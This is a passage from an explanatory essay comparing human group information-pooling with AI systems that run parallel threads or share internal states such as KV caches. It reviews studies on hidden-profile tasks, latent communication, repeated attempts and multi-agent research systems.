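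People can't average their connection strengths as copies of a model can, because no two brains have the same connections, so the strength of a connection in one brain is useless to another. A teacher can only produce sentences, and the student has to change her own brain until she could say similar things. If a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, its copies can exchange 16 trillion bits in one round of averaging. Saying that many bits aloud at 39 bits per second would take about 13,000 years.

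The size is misleading here too, because the computers calculate the changes from the training texts, and one copy could read all those texts itself given enough time. The practical advantage is still large, because a thousand copies can read as much text in a day as one could in almost three years.

Hinton's argument is about sharing what minds have learned, not what they are thinking at the moment. All running copies of a chatbot have the same weights, so they share everything learned in training, but none has access to the others' conversations. Two doctors with identical training still have to tell each other about their patients. The threads of one mind would likewise have to exchange their current work, whether as text, hidden states or KV caches.

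Both sorts of direct sharing require the common format that Bostrom mentioned, and some digital minds wouldn't have one. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he gives the example of the first "whole brain emulations", which would be detailed computer simulations of particular human brains and couldn't easily swap memories.

The cache format may also have to match very closely. When Deng and colleagues replaced the keys in a model's cache with similar keys the same model had computed for other texts, the cache became useless. If threads went on learning separately, their formats might drift apart until the threads could no longer read each other's caches. A mind might then have to choose between letting its threads specialise and letting them share thoughts directly, although averaging the threads' changes often enough would keep them alike.

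### Is bandwidth what limits human teams?

Groups can fail to use everything their members know even when they have plenty of time to mention every relevant fact, so slow speech can't be the whole explanation. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks where the facts that everyone in the group knows favour one option but all the facts together favour another.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, while Candidate B has three good and six bad. Three judges all know A's bad points and B's good points, but each knows only two of A's good points and two of B's bad points. Each judge sees more bad than good in A and more good than bad in B, so all three will prefer B unless they pool what they know.

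*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports an early experiment of this type. Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four good points each. When every student read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When each student read only two of his good points but all of his bad ones, 18% of 38 groups chose him.

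The students knew that other members might have different information. But in groups where most members initially preferred the same inferior candidate, support for him rose from 61% to 75% after discussion. After the discussion, students remembered more of the good points of the winning candidate, most of which everyone had known from the start. Seven of the split-information groups chose the best candidate, and in each of them at least two members had already preferred him.

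Stasser and Titus explain part of this with simple probability. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which makes the imbalance worse.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies and found that groups with hidden profiles were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. The groups with hidden profiles also talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew, as *Consilience* (2026) notes.

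Limited bandwidth can't explain these failures. In the student experiment, each group had 24 facts that were each known to only one member. At ten seconds per fact, a group could have shared them all in four minutes. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, gave groups up to 15 minutes to choose a candidate for a university job. The groups stopped after less than nine minutes on average. Of the 44 groups in the main analysis, 23 chose correctly, and the researchers found no clear difference in how long the successful and unsuccessful groups had talked.

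Conflicting goals can't explain all of the failures either. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which researchers gave everyone the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but most groups still chose the inferior option. Bostrom expected AI copies with a common goal to avoid many of the problems of human groups. The copies might avoid conflicts over goals but still fail to mention what the others need to know.

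Researchers disagree about how much better sharing would help. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that a single member had known beforehand. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, had people read their own share of the facts and then the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. The readers still hardly ever solved the task. They seem to have judged new facts by how well those facts supported the option they already favoured, a bias that more bandwidth would not correct.

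Bandwidth matters when nobody knows which facts are relevant. A specialist who has read 10,000 articles of 5,000 words each would need more than 5,500 hours to read them aloud. Her colleagues must rely on her to choose what to tell them, and she may not know what they would find useful.

### Do identical copies pool facts better?

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 language models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Single copies of a model that had all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, but groups of copies that had to pool the facts by talking were right only 30.1%. The groups did worse even though copies of one model use words in the same way and don't compete for promotions, which might seem to give them an advantage over people.

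In one task, four copies must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four are told that West City is across a bridge, that East Town is through a tunnel and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One copy is also told that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact looks decisive alone, but together they rule out West City. Two other facts, about a fire and a supply truck on its way to the tunnel, rule out East Town in the same way. The right answer is North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

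On this and two similar tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 copies did worse than the human groups after discussion (23.3%), but a single copy with all the facts did better than people who had them (73.3%).

Li and colleagues then made each copy state everything it knew at the start. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could use the facts well once they had them, but it was difficult to get the copies to mention them. In a separate test on three tasks, asking GPT-4.1's copies to share all their information raised the score to only 46.7%.

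A less demanding procedure also worked well. For two rounds, each copy gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. The copies then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 got 80% of the 18 tasks right this way, even though nobody told the copies that they had different information. Changing the rules of the conversation made a large difference while the copies still communicated in text.

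The tasks exaggerate how badly groups usually do. Li and colleagues designed them so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, and they screened most of the tasks to keep only those that GPT-4.1 could solve with all the facts but not with only some of them. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at asking what the others know. But better reasoning by itself didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 67% of the tasks right after discussion, while versions of GPT-5 did no better than some smaller models.

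The best argument for a mind whose parts share whole thoughts is probably that threads that automatically share everything can't leave out a fact. In these tasks, though, having the copies state all their facts in ordinary sentences worked nearly as well as giving one copy all the information.

### What language is good for

Language compresses thoughts in useful ways, although the argument that an AI could avoid putting thoughts into words presents it mainly as an obstacle. If one strong chess player says "Sicilian Najdorf" to another, the other knows where every piece stands after a particular sequence of ten moves. Two words are enough because both players already know the opening as a single chunk.

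Languages seem to be fairly good at this sort of compression. *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* describes a trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. A language with one word would be easy to learn but couldn't distinguish anything, while a language with a separate word for every possible thought would be impossible to learn. Researchers have found that words for colours, numbers and relatives tend to be close to the best compromises between these extremes. *Universals of word order reflect optimization of grammars for efficient communication* makes a similar case for grammar by comparing 51 real languages with randomly constructed alternatives.

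Words also prevent small errors from building up. Suppose a hundred people pass on a length by holding their hands apart, and each adds a random error of about one centimetre. The final length will typically be off by about ten centimetres. If they pass on the words "thirty centimetres" instead, each person can hear them slightly differently and still repeat them exactly. Tokens have the same advantage over hidden states, whose numbers can drift a little at each step.

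The predictability of language also helps. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits, but in English each carries only about one bit. The rest is redundancy, which lets readers understand "the cat sta on the mta". A code without redundancy would be shorter, but a single wrong letter could turn one message into another.

Language works poorly for things that people seldom need to describe exactly. Most people can recognise an old classmate in a crowd, but few could describe her well enough for a stranger to find her without a photograph. A mind might have many other thoughts that are as hard to describe as a face. Its threads could each form those thoughts without help if they were identical and had seen the same things, but if they had seen different things, passing on a hidden state might save a very long description.

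Threads that share their internal states instead of text still have to select what matters. A thread that summarizes its work in a few sentences makes that selection for the others, and it may leave out a fact they need. If a thousand threads each share 100,000 tokens' worth of internal states, every thread receives the equivalent of 100 million tokens and has to find the important parts itself.

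## Do AI systems do better when they share internal states?

Sharing internal states could help most when models have read different texts or differ from one another, and engineers have built many systems to try it. Normally, the sending model turns its hidden states into tokens, and the receiving model turns those tokens back into hidden states of its own. The new systems are meant to avoid this conversion, which *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, calls the "language bottleneck".

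Systems differ in what they send. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender passes on the hidden states from its last layer, a small trained network adjusts them, and the receiver takes them as input in place of words. The two systems that other researchers have checked most closely send KV caches instead.

### Translating a cache

One model's KV cache is normally meaningless to another model. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, therefore trained a translator. It works like this:

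1. Both models read the same question, and each computes its own KV cache.
2. Software pairs up their tokens, because different models can split the same word differently. It also pairs up their layers, starting from the last.
3. For each layer, a trained network takes both caches and computes a correction to the receiver's cache.
4. A trained switch decides whether to add the correction in that layer.
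5. The receiver writes its answer using the corrected cache.

Training changes only the translator, not the two language models. The main receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 600 million parameters. Across four multiple-choice tests, the translated caches raised its accuracy by an average of 9.6 to 11.9 percentage points, depending on the sender. When the sender instead wrote a short analysis for the receiver to read, the gain was 3.1 to 5.4 points smaller.

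Cache-to-Cache was also about 2.5 times as fast as communicating through text. In one test, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write an analysis of about 80 tokens, while the translator took 0.09 seconds to combine the caches.

One of Fu's own results already suggested that the content of the messages didn't explain all of the improvement. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the receiver scored 35.5% alone and 42.9% with a cache from a different model. It still scored 42.2% when the sender was a copy of itself that had read the same question and knew nothing extra.

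### Passing caches down a line of copies

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system that needs no translator because all its members are copies of one model. In one version, four copies work in turn as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, and only the solver writes text. The planner reads the question and then runs for a few dozen steps without choosing any tokens. At each step it multiplies its final hidden state by a fixed matrix, which makes the state more like an ordinary input, and feeds the result back in, much as Coconut does. The critic then receives the planner's whole KV cache, which the system places in front of the critic's own, and continues in the same way.

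Across nine tests, LatentMAS in this arrangement was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single model. In another arrangement, where specialists report to a summariser, it was 13.3% more accurate. It was only 2.8% and 4.6% more accurate than teams of the same design that communicated in text, but it was about four times as fast.

Most of the improvement therefore came from working as a team. On medical exam questions, for example, a model with eight billion parameters scored 53.0% alone, 75.0% in a text team and 75.3% in a latent team. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems from 2024, the same model scored 56.7% in a latent team and 53.3% in a text team, a difference of one problem.

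Zou and colleagues also calculate that one latent step in this model can hold as much information as about 377 tokens. They base this on the width of the hidden state and an assumption about how models store meanings, so it is an estimate of capacity, not a measurement of what the model used. In their experiments, accuracy stopped improving after 40 to 80 steps and sometimes fell. They also prove that receiving a cache is equivalent to receiving the earlier copies' outputs directly, so the transfer loses nothing from those outputs and adds nothing to them, as one would expect between identical models.

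### What happens if the message is about something else?

Doctors testing a drug give some patients a placebo because taking any pill might help. Researchers can test latent communication similarly, by giving the receiver a message that the sender produced for a different question. This message has the right format and comes from the right model, but its content is useless. If the receiver does just as well with it as with the correct message, the content wasn't what helped.

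*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on the released version of Cache-to-Cache and on LatentMAS. The table shows results for four of the paper's five cases, in percentage points.

| System and test | Gain over the receiver alone | Advantage of the right message over a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache, OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 13.40 | 0.00 |
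| Cache-to-Cache, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS, ARC-Challenge | 4.86 | 0.60 |

On MMLU-Redux, the receiver did slightly better with messages about other questions than with the right ones. The right message's advantage never exceeded 0.60 points in any of the five cases. Wu and colleagues also trained several new translators for Cache-to-Cache to check whether the released one was unusual. The results were consistent with no difference between right and wrong messages in 13 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was only a few points in the other seven.

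If a channel carries knowledge, it should carry more when the sender is more capable. Wu and colleagues tested senders with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The senders' own accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by almost 30 points over this range, but the receiver's rose by only 3.5.

In Fu's main experiment, the translator had 478 million trained parameters, nearly as many as the receiver. Useless messages probably helped so much because the translator learned to make the receiver better at multiple-choice questions whatever the sender transmitted. That would also explain why a copy of the receiver was almost as good a sender as a different model. But this isn't the same as ordinary extra training, since training the receiver directly on the same examples brought it to only 36.8% on MMLU-Redux.

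### When the receiver needs to know something

The placebo test could also find no sign of communication if the receiver can already solve the problem alone, since the other model's internal states would then add little. To distinguish this from a lack of communication, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested LatentMAS on questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone.

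The sender read four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver, which never saw the facts, had to answer which of the four names went with a certain word. Guessing would get 25% right. With the sender's cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a sender that had read irrelevant facts, it got 23 to 25% right.

The receiver got only 11% of questions right when it had a cache meant for another question, because it usually gave the answer that fit the other sender's facts. This is good evidence that it was using the cache, and that a latent message can mislead the receiver.

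The researchers then used ordinary test questions that the receiver could often answer alone. On school arithmetic, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the right cache or a wrong one. Across seven combinations of model and test in the Qwen3 family, the right cache changed the score by between −0.4 and 1.5 points. Statistical tests ruled out a benefit as large as 2.8 points, the figure Cheng and colleagues took from Zou's reported improvement over text teams. Two tests with a model from another family also showed no benefit, but were too imprecise to rule out one of 2.8 points.

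Some of the ordinary questions came from public training sets, so the models may have seen them before and had less need for messages. But the caches clearly had some effect. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache made no clear difference.

Cheng and colleagues tried the invented facts on two other systems, Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, which passes on only some of a cache's layers (11 of 36 in this test). They also put the facts directly into the receiver's prompt as text.

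| System | Right message | Message for another question | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 99.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 99.8% |

Cache-to-Cache transmitted none of the private facts, as far as the test could detect, and KVComm transmitted only a little. The test wasn't quite fair to Cache-to-Cache, because its translator had learned to combine two readings of the same text, and the researchers tested only one released version. They included the text condition to check that the receiver could do the task, not to compare text with caches. Still, each fact fit in one short sentence, and every receiver could use the facts almost perfectly when they were given as text. Mistral-Nemo, a model from a different developer, scored nearly 100% with text and 85% with the cache that LatentMAS passed on.

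### Can the right message help on ordinary problems?

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, July 2026), a smaller study, found more variation. It tested LatentMAS with no message, the right message, messages about other problems, and a message the receiver had produced for itself with the same amount of computation.

On school arithmetic, the right message lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.00 point compared with no message, while messages about other problems lowered it by 6.17 points. The right content therefore improved accuracy by 5.17 points, nearly offsetting the disruption caused by receiving a message. For the larger Qwen3-8B, messages about other problems raised accuracy by 3.96 points, which was 2.29 points more than the right message did.

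On harder competition problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 15 points when it received a message about the problem it was solving. Messages about other problems raised accuracy by 8.33 points, so the right content added the other 6.67. Qwen3-8B gained 10 points with the right messages and about eight with messages about other problems.

These numbers are rough because Zhang and Emu used only 40 to 100 problems per test. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.67 points runs from 0.4 to 12.5. Cheng and colleagues tested the same small model on school arithmetic, with 2,500 answers per condition, and estimated the value of the right message at 1.5 points, so 5.17 is probably too high. Their study didn't include the competition problems, however, and messages could plausibly matter more when the receiver often fails without one.

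A helpful message doesn't always have to come from another copy of the model. On school arithmetic, Qwen3-4B did about as well with the message it had produced for itself as with the one from the other copies, so the benefit there may have come from thinking about the problem for longer.

### Sending a draft

With Draft-KV, Wu tried to build a channel that does depend on its content. Cache-to-Cache sends the cache that the sender computed while reading the question, which can't reflect anything the sender works out later. In Draft-KV, the sender first writes an answer with a brief explanation, then sends the part of the cache that belongs to this draft.

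A translator with about one million parameters converts the draft's cache into the receiver's format, and the receiver reads it as a separate memory. Training has three stages. First, the receiver has to reproduce a text it hasn't seen, using only the sender's cache, so the translator has to carry the text's content. The receiver then learns to answer questions using drafts that may be wrong. Finally, it trains on science questions, with a penalty if a message meant for another question makes its answers too much worse.

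This channel passes the placebo test easily. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and a model with only half a billion parameters as the receiver, the scores on MMLU-Redux were:

- 37.45% for the receiver alone
- 36.40% with a message meant for another question
- 72.05% with the same draft as text
- 75.04% for the sender alone
- 78.04% with the right latent message

So the right message was worth more than 40 points. Wu and colleagues also tested a smaller sender. Its right message beat a wrong one by 28 points when it sent the cache for its draft, but by only 0.1 when it sent the cache for the question. The receiver benefited from what the sender had worked out, but gained almost nothing from the sender's reading of a question they could both read.

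Draft-KV beat text in 33 of 35 combinations of models and tests, by 5.9 points on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that the cache preserves information that the text loses. But the sender's own score suggests that much of the gap arose because the receiver sometimes failed to use an answer that the text contained. The sender had to end each draft by stating its chosen option in full, so a receiver that copied this option would have scored 75.04%. The tiny receiver, reading the text, scored three points less.

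Draft-KV should then help less when the receiver is better at reading text, and it does. With the same sender, it beat text by an average of 8.1 points across five tests when the receiver had half a billion parameters, but by only 2.1 points when the receiver had four billion. The larger receiver also scored 79.0% on MMLU-Redux when reading drafts as text, which was higher than the sender's score, so combining two models' knowledge doesn't require a latent channel. The comparison also favours Draft-KV because researchers trained its translator for this task, while the receivers of text weren't trained to use another model's drafts.

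### When each model has half of the evidence

Two models are most like human specialists when each knows something the other doesn't. Wu and colleagues tested this with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, dividing the relevant passages between a sender and a receiver. On one set of questions, the sender, Qwen3-8B, scored 35.2% alone with its passages, and the smaller receiver scored 32.3% with the others. Together they scored 42.5% using Draft-KV, but only 34.6% when the receiver read the sender's draft as text.

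This is probably the best evidence that a latent message can carry useful information that a written answer leaves out. The sender wrote its draft without seeing the receiver's passages, so it may have omitted a fact that seemed unimportant, as people do in hidden-profile experiments. But the experiment didn't compare Draft-KV with the simplest remedy, sending the receiver the other half of the passages.

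Communication also didn't always help. In seven of 14 combinations, Draft-KV did better than either model alone, but in the other seven, one of the models did better alone. With the weakest sender, the message lowered the receiver's accuracy from 32.3% to 21.9%.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports more evidence that shared internal states can carry content between agents. Its agents are diffusion models, like DiffusionGemma. Messages about the wrong example made the receiving agent do worse, and when the researchers replaced one fact in a message with another, the receiver's answer moved towards the new fact.

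The study also found that the best time to share depended on the task. In one task, the first agent's message determined what the second should calculate, so a message sent at the end came too late. In another, each agent first had to make sense of its own evidence, and early, repeated exchanges could disrupt that work. If the threads of a single mind shared everything immediately, they might keep interrupting one another.

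### Whose caches can a model read?

Deng and colleagues gave one copy of a model a passage and another copy the same passage with the answer blanked out, then tried several ways of combining their internal states. The second copy answered 18% of the questions correctly by itself and 66.5% when it could read the full passage. Replacing its keys with others never clearly helped. When it kept its own cache and could also use the first copy's, it answered 55.5% correctly without training and 69.5% after some training, about as well as when it could read the full passage.

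Fu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. The receiver averaged 20.7% when they replaced its cache with the translated one and 44.9% when they combined the two.

For hidden states, by contrast, overwriting the receiver's states with the sender's worked better than adding the sender's to them, although the researchers had to supply the right position and layer. These results suggest that the best way for the receiver to take in information depends on what is sent, at least in the one model family where Deng's team got sharing to work. *Beyond tokens*, which compares 18 methods, had concluded that designers can mostly make these two choices independently.

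Reading the caches of a slightly different model was much harder. After training on its own caches, the receiver could use those of a version further trained to follow instructions, but not those of versions specialised in code or mathematics, even though all of them started from the same model and had the same design. On a similarity measure where identical caches score 1, the instruction-following version's cache scored 0.9994 and the code version's scored 0.9933. So the formats of threads that learned separately might diverge quite soon.

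A trained translator can bridge larger differences. Draft-KV carried useful content from a Llama model to a Qwen model, even though different companies made them. However, Wu and colleagues trained a separate translator for each pair of models. Ten different models would need 90 translators for each to read the other nine.

Having many senders causes problems even when they are all copies of the receiver. Deng and colleagues let the receiver consult several caches, only one of which came from a copy that had seen the answer. With a single cache, access to the answer raised accuracy by 64 points compared with control conditions. With eight caches, it raised accuracy by only 16.5 points, because the receiver often failed to find the useful one.

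### Do parallel minds escape the losses of language?

The claim that sharing internal states is faster is fairly well supported, because the sender doesn't have to write its message one token at a time. The speedup is less impressive when the message doesn't change the answer, since sending no message would be even faster.

The evidence that latent messages convey more than text is weak. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Markus Wenzel (2026) that found a latent channel matched text but never beat it. Draft-KV did beat text, but mostly with receivers that were poor readers, and the text contained only the sender's draft. When Cheng and colleagues wrote out all the private facts, text did about as well as the caches or better.

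These experiments are also a poor test of the claim that minds could share whole thoughts. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most tasks needed only a short answer that language conveys very well, such as a number, a name or one of four options. Nobody in these studies tried to send something like a face, a half-formed plan or a mathematician's sense that an approach will fail. Most experiments also involved one message at a time, not several workers writing into a shared cache simultaneously. Larger models' hidden states might contain more useful information, or the models might read text so well that the remaining advantage of sharing those states disappears.

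A better test would give several copies of a strong model different long documents before telling them the question. One group could share caches, another summaries, and a third the complete documents, all with the same time limit. As with the 50,000-token contract, the group sharing caches should do better than the group sharing summaries. If it only matched the group sharing complete documents but took less time, the advantage would be practical.

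Identical copies of an AI system can easily read each other's caches, but they could also have recomputed them from the full text. Sharing could help different systems more, because they can't always recompute each other's states, but they also have the most trouble reading them.

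## What have AI systems gained from many lines of thought at once?

Developers already run AI systems with many lines of thought. In most of these systems, the lines exchange ordinary text or nothing. In the simplest design, copies of a model attempt the same problem separately. In another, the copies can read each other's reasoning as they write it. In a third, one copy divides a task and hands out the parts. All three designs do more computing in a given time than a single copy does, so it is easy to mistake gains from the extra computing for gains from thinking in parallel.

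### Many attempts at one problem

To make repeated attempts, software gives a model the same problem k times. Each attempt starts from scratch, without access to the others. Someone then has to choose one of the k answers, by checking them or by taking a vote.

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 99.997% chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 independent attempts.

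That only helps someone who can recognise the right answer. Suppose the model also gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and its other attempts all end in different mistakes. Someone who can check the answers will find the right one. Someone who picks an answer at random will be right 10% of the time, as with a single attempt. A vote will nearly always choose the common wrong answer, because about 40 of the 100 attempts will agree on it and only about ten will be right.

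Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, but checking the answers can also help with problems that a model usually gets wrong.

The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently. Suppose a model solves one problem out of 100 on its first try. If it has a 1% chance of solving each problem, it will solve about 63 of them with 100 attempts at each. If it always solves that one problem and never solves the others, it will still solve only one.

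One copy could also make all the attempts in turn, so running them in parallel only shortens the wait.

Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether a vote among several solutions works better than one longer line of thought that uses the same number of tokens. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra had five openly available models use a fixed number of tokens either for separate solutions followed by a vote or for a series of attempts that each built on the last. The series did better in about 96% of the comparisons. But in *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues found that repeatedly telling a model to keep thinking first raised its accuracy and then lowered it. A vote among shorter solutions worked better with the same number of tokens. Perhaps a longer line of thought helps when each step gives the model something to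 improve, but lowers accuracy when the model has already finished.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics suits repeated attempts because a computer can check the answers. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that nobody then has to trust the model, but that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem.

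A model can solve some problems on some attempts but not others. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open research problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve. Epoch, a research organisation that tests AI systems, then found that three other models or versions could solve it "at least some of the time". If a model had a 25% chance of success on each attempt, ten independent attempts would give it a 94% chance of solving the problem at least once.

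Successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on August 1, 2026, that its model Astra had made ten advances in mathematics, including solutions to three Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success but didn't disclose how many, so Astra's success rate is unknown.

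At least one of the ten results may not have needed an unusual amount of computing. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes a commentator who said that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since proved it in ordinary chat windows. Zvi thinks the obstacle is often just that nobody has asked a model the right question. However, the people who asked Sol and Fable already knew that the problem was within an AI's reach, which gave those models an advantage.

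*FrontierMath Erdős* fixes its questions in advance so that failures are counted. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems then listed as open on his website, for their difficulty and mathematical interest. To solve one, an AI has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Epoch AI (2026) allows one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

Those two solutions weren't picked from many separate runs, so they are evidence of what one run can do, but little evidence of what repeated attempts would add. If Astra had a 3% chance of solving each problem per attempt, 100 attempts at each would solve about 65 of the 68 and cost roughly $2 million. But if two of the problems happened to suit it and the rest were beyond it, the extra attempts wouldn't solve any more of them.

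By late October 2026, Epoch listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. So at least 17 could be solved with existing methods, though not necessarily by Astra.

Solving in three days a problem that mathematicians had left open for decades is a practical difference. A Lean proof, like other machine proofs that people can check step by step, doesn't show a difference in principle or in understanding.

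### Threads that read each other's work

Independent attempts waste effort, because no copy can use what another has found. Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025), in *Hogwild! Inference*, let the copies share a KV cache while they write:

1. Several copies of one model get the same problem, with instructions that suggest they cooperate.
2. All the copies write at the same time, one token each per step. Each can immediately use the keys and values of the others' new tokens.
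3. When a copy finishes a paragraph, the software moves it to the end of a shared history, like a message in a group chat.
4. After every thousand tokens or so, the software adds a question to one copy's text, asking whether it is doing redundant work.

The copies can share a cache even though they see the text in different orders. A token's key normally depends on its position, so each copy would need its own keys for the same paragraph. But the models in these experiments encode position by rotating queries and keys, and position affects their match only through the difference between their angles. Rotating a query back by 100 places therefore has the same effect as moving the whole paragraph forward by 100. The software stores each paragraph once and rotates the queries to fit each copy's order.

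The main test used QwQ-32B on 817 mathematical problems that usually take thousands of tokens to solve. After the same number of steps, two copies working together were more accurate than one, and three or four were more accurate still. Nobody had trained the copies to cooperate this way, but they made plans, pointed out each other's mistakes and sometimes changed course when they noticed they were duplicating work.

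This comparison gave the two copies twice as many tokens as the single one. In a fairer comparison, two copies worked separately, and the model then read both solutions and gave an answer. That also improved on a single copy, but by less than letting the copies read each other's work. So communication seems to have helped beyond the effect of the extra tokens.

Writing extra tokens can also take little extra time. When a computer runs a model for one user, it spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and once fetched, they can be used for several threads. In one of Rodionov's measurements, a step took about 50 milliseconds with one thread and 58 with four, so the computer wrote four tokens in little more time than one. The advantage is smaller on a busy server, which could use the same capacity to answer other people's questions.

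The copies had limits as collaborators. Models with 1.7 billion parameters, and to a lesser extent those with four billion, strayed from the problem. GPT-4o also rated how well the copies worked together, on a scale from 1 to 6. Copies that could read each other's unfinished paragraphs scored higher than copies that could read only finished ones, but none received a 6.

Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025), in *Group Think*, tried a similar method on simpler tasks. In one, the threads had to produce lists, such as 100 male names. If four threads each pick 25 different names at random from the same 100, without seeing one another's choices, together they will find only about 68 different names. Threads that can see all the choices can avoid repeats. In the experiment, the threads began to specialise without being told to, with some listing English names and others Greek, Roman or Asian ones.

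At first, a group of n threads filled the list almost n times as fast as one thread, but the advantage shrank as the list neared completion. On a second task, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in small networks, four threads took about half as long as one. Neither task is much like a hard intellectual problem, but both clearly show the benefit of communication. With few tokens, separate threads did about as well as communicating ones, because coordination also uses tokens. With more threads or longer texts, separate threads repeated one another more and fell behind.

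On the third task, programming, one thread stopped improving far short of a complete program, while groups of four or more often came close to one. The researchers had asked a stronger model to write problems that a single line of reasoning could solve in 5,000 tokens, so this result doesn't necessarily show that a group can solve problems an individual can't.

These systems come closer to multithreaded cognition than separate attempts do. Several lines of written reasoning advance together, and one can change direction mid-sentence in response to text just added to another. So far, the main measured benefit is that these systems reach an answer sooner.

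### A lead agent and its helpers

Larger systems usually divide the work explicitly. They use agents, which are language models that work on a task in a loop, using tools such as a search engine. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one that answers questions by searching the web:

1. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, in case the window fills up.
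2. It creates subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each of them part of the question.
3. Each subagent searches separately, with its own context window, and reports its main findings.
4. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to create more subagents.
5. When the research is complete, another agent adds citations.

On Anthropic's own test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as its leader and Claude Sonnet 4 as its subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched one by one and failed.

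This comparison didn't hold the number of tokens equal. Anthropic says that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On another test of web research, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

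Creating several subagents at once, each using several tools at once, still cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Separate context windows also let the subagents read more in total than one window could hold. Other systems get the same benefit by dividing a long text among copies with small memories.

Poor communication caused some of the failures. In an early version, three subagents received a vague instruction to research a shortage of computer chips. One investigated the car industry's shortage in 2021, while the other two duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Early lead agents sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. In the system Anthropic described, subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them while they worked and had to wait for the slowest to finish. Threads that shared a cache might have noticed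 the duplication within a sentence.

In January 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, introduced a model whose lead agent had learned in training how to divide work among subagents. It could direct up to 100 of them, but Moonshot reported that this made some tasks only up to 4.5 times as fast. During training, lead agents tended to do everything themselves, so Moonshot at first rewarded them for creating subagents. It also measured each task by its longest chain of steps, counting only the slowest subagent at each stage, so an extra subagent helped only if it shortened the chain.

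### One agent or several for the same cost?

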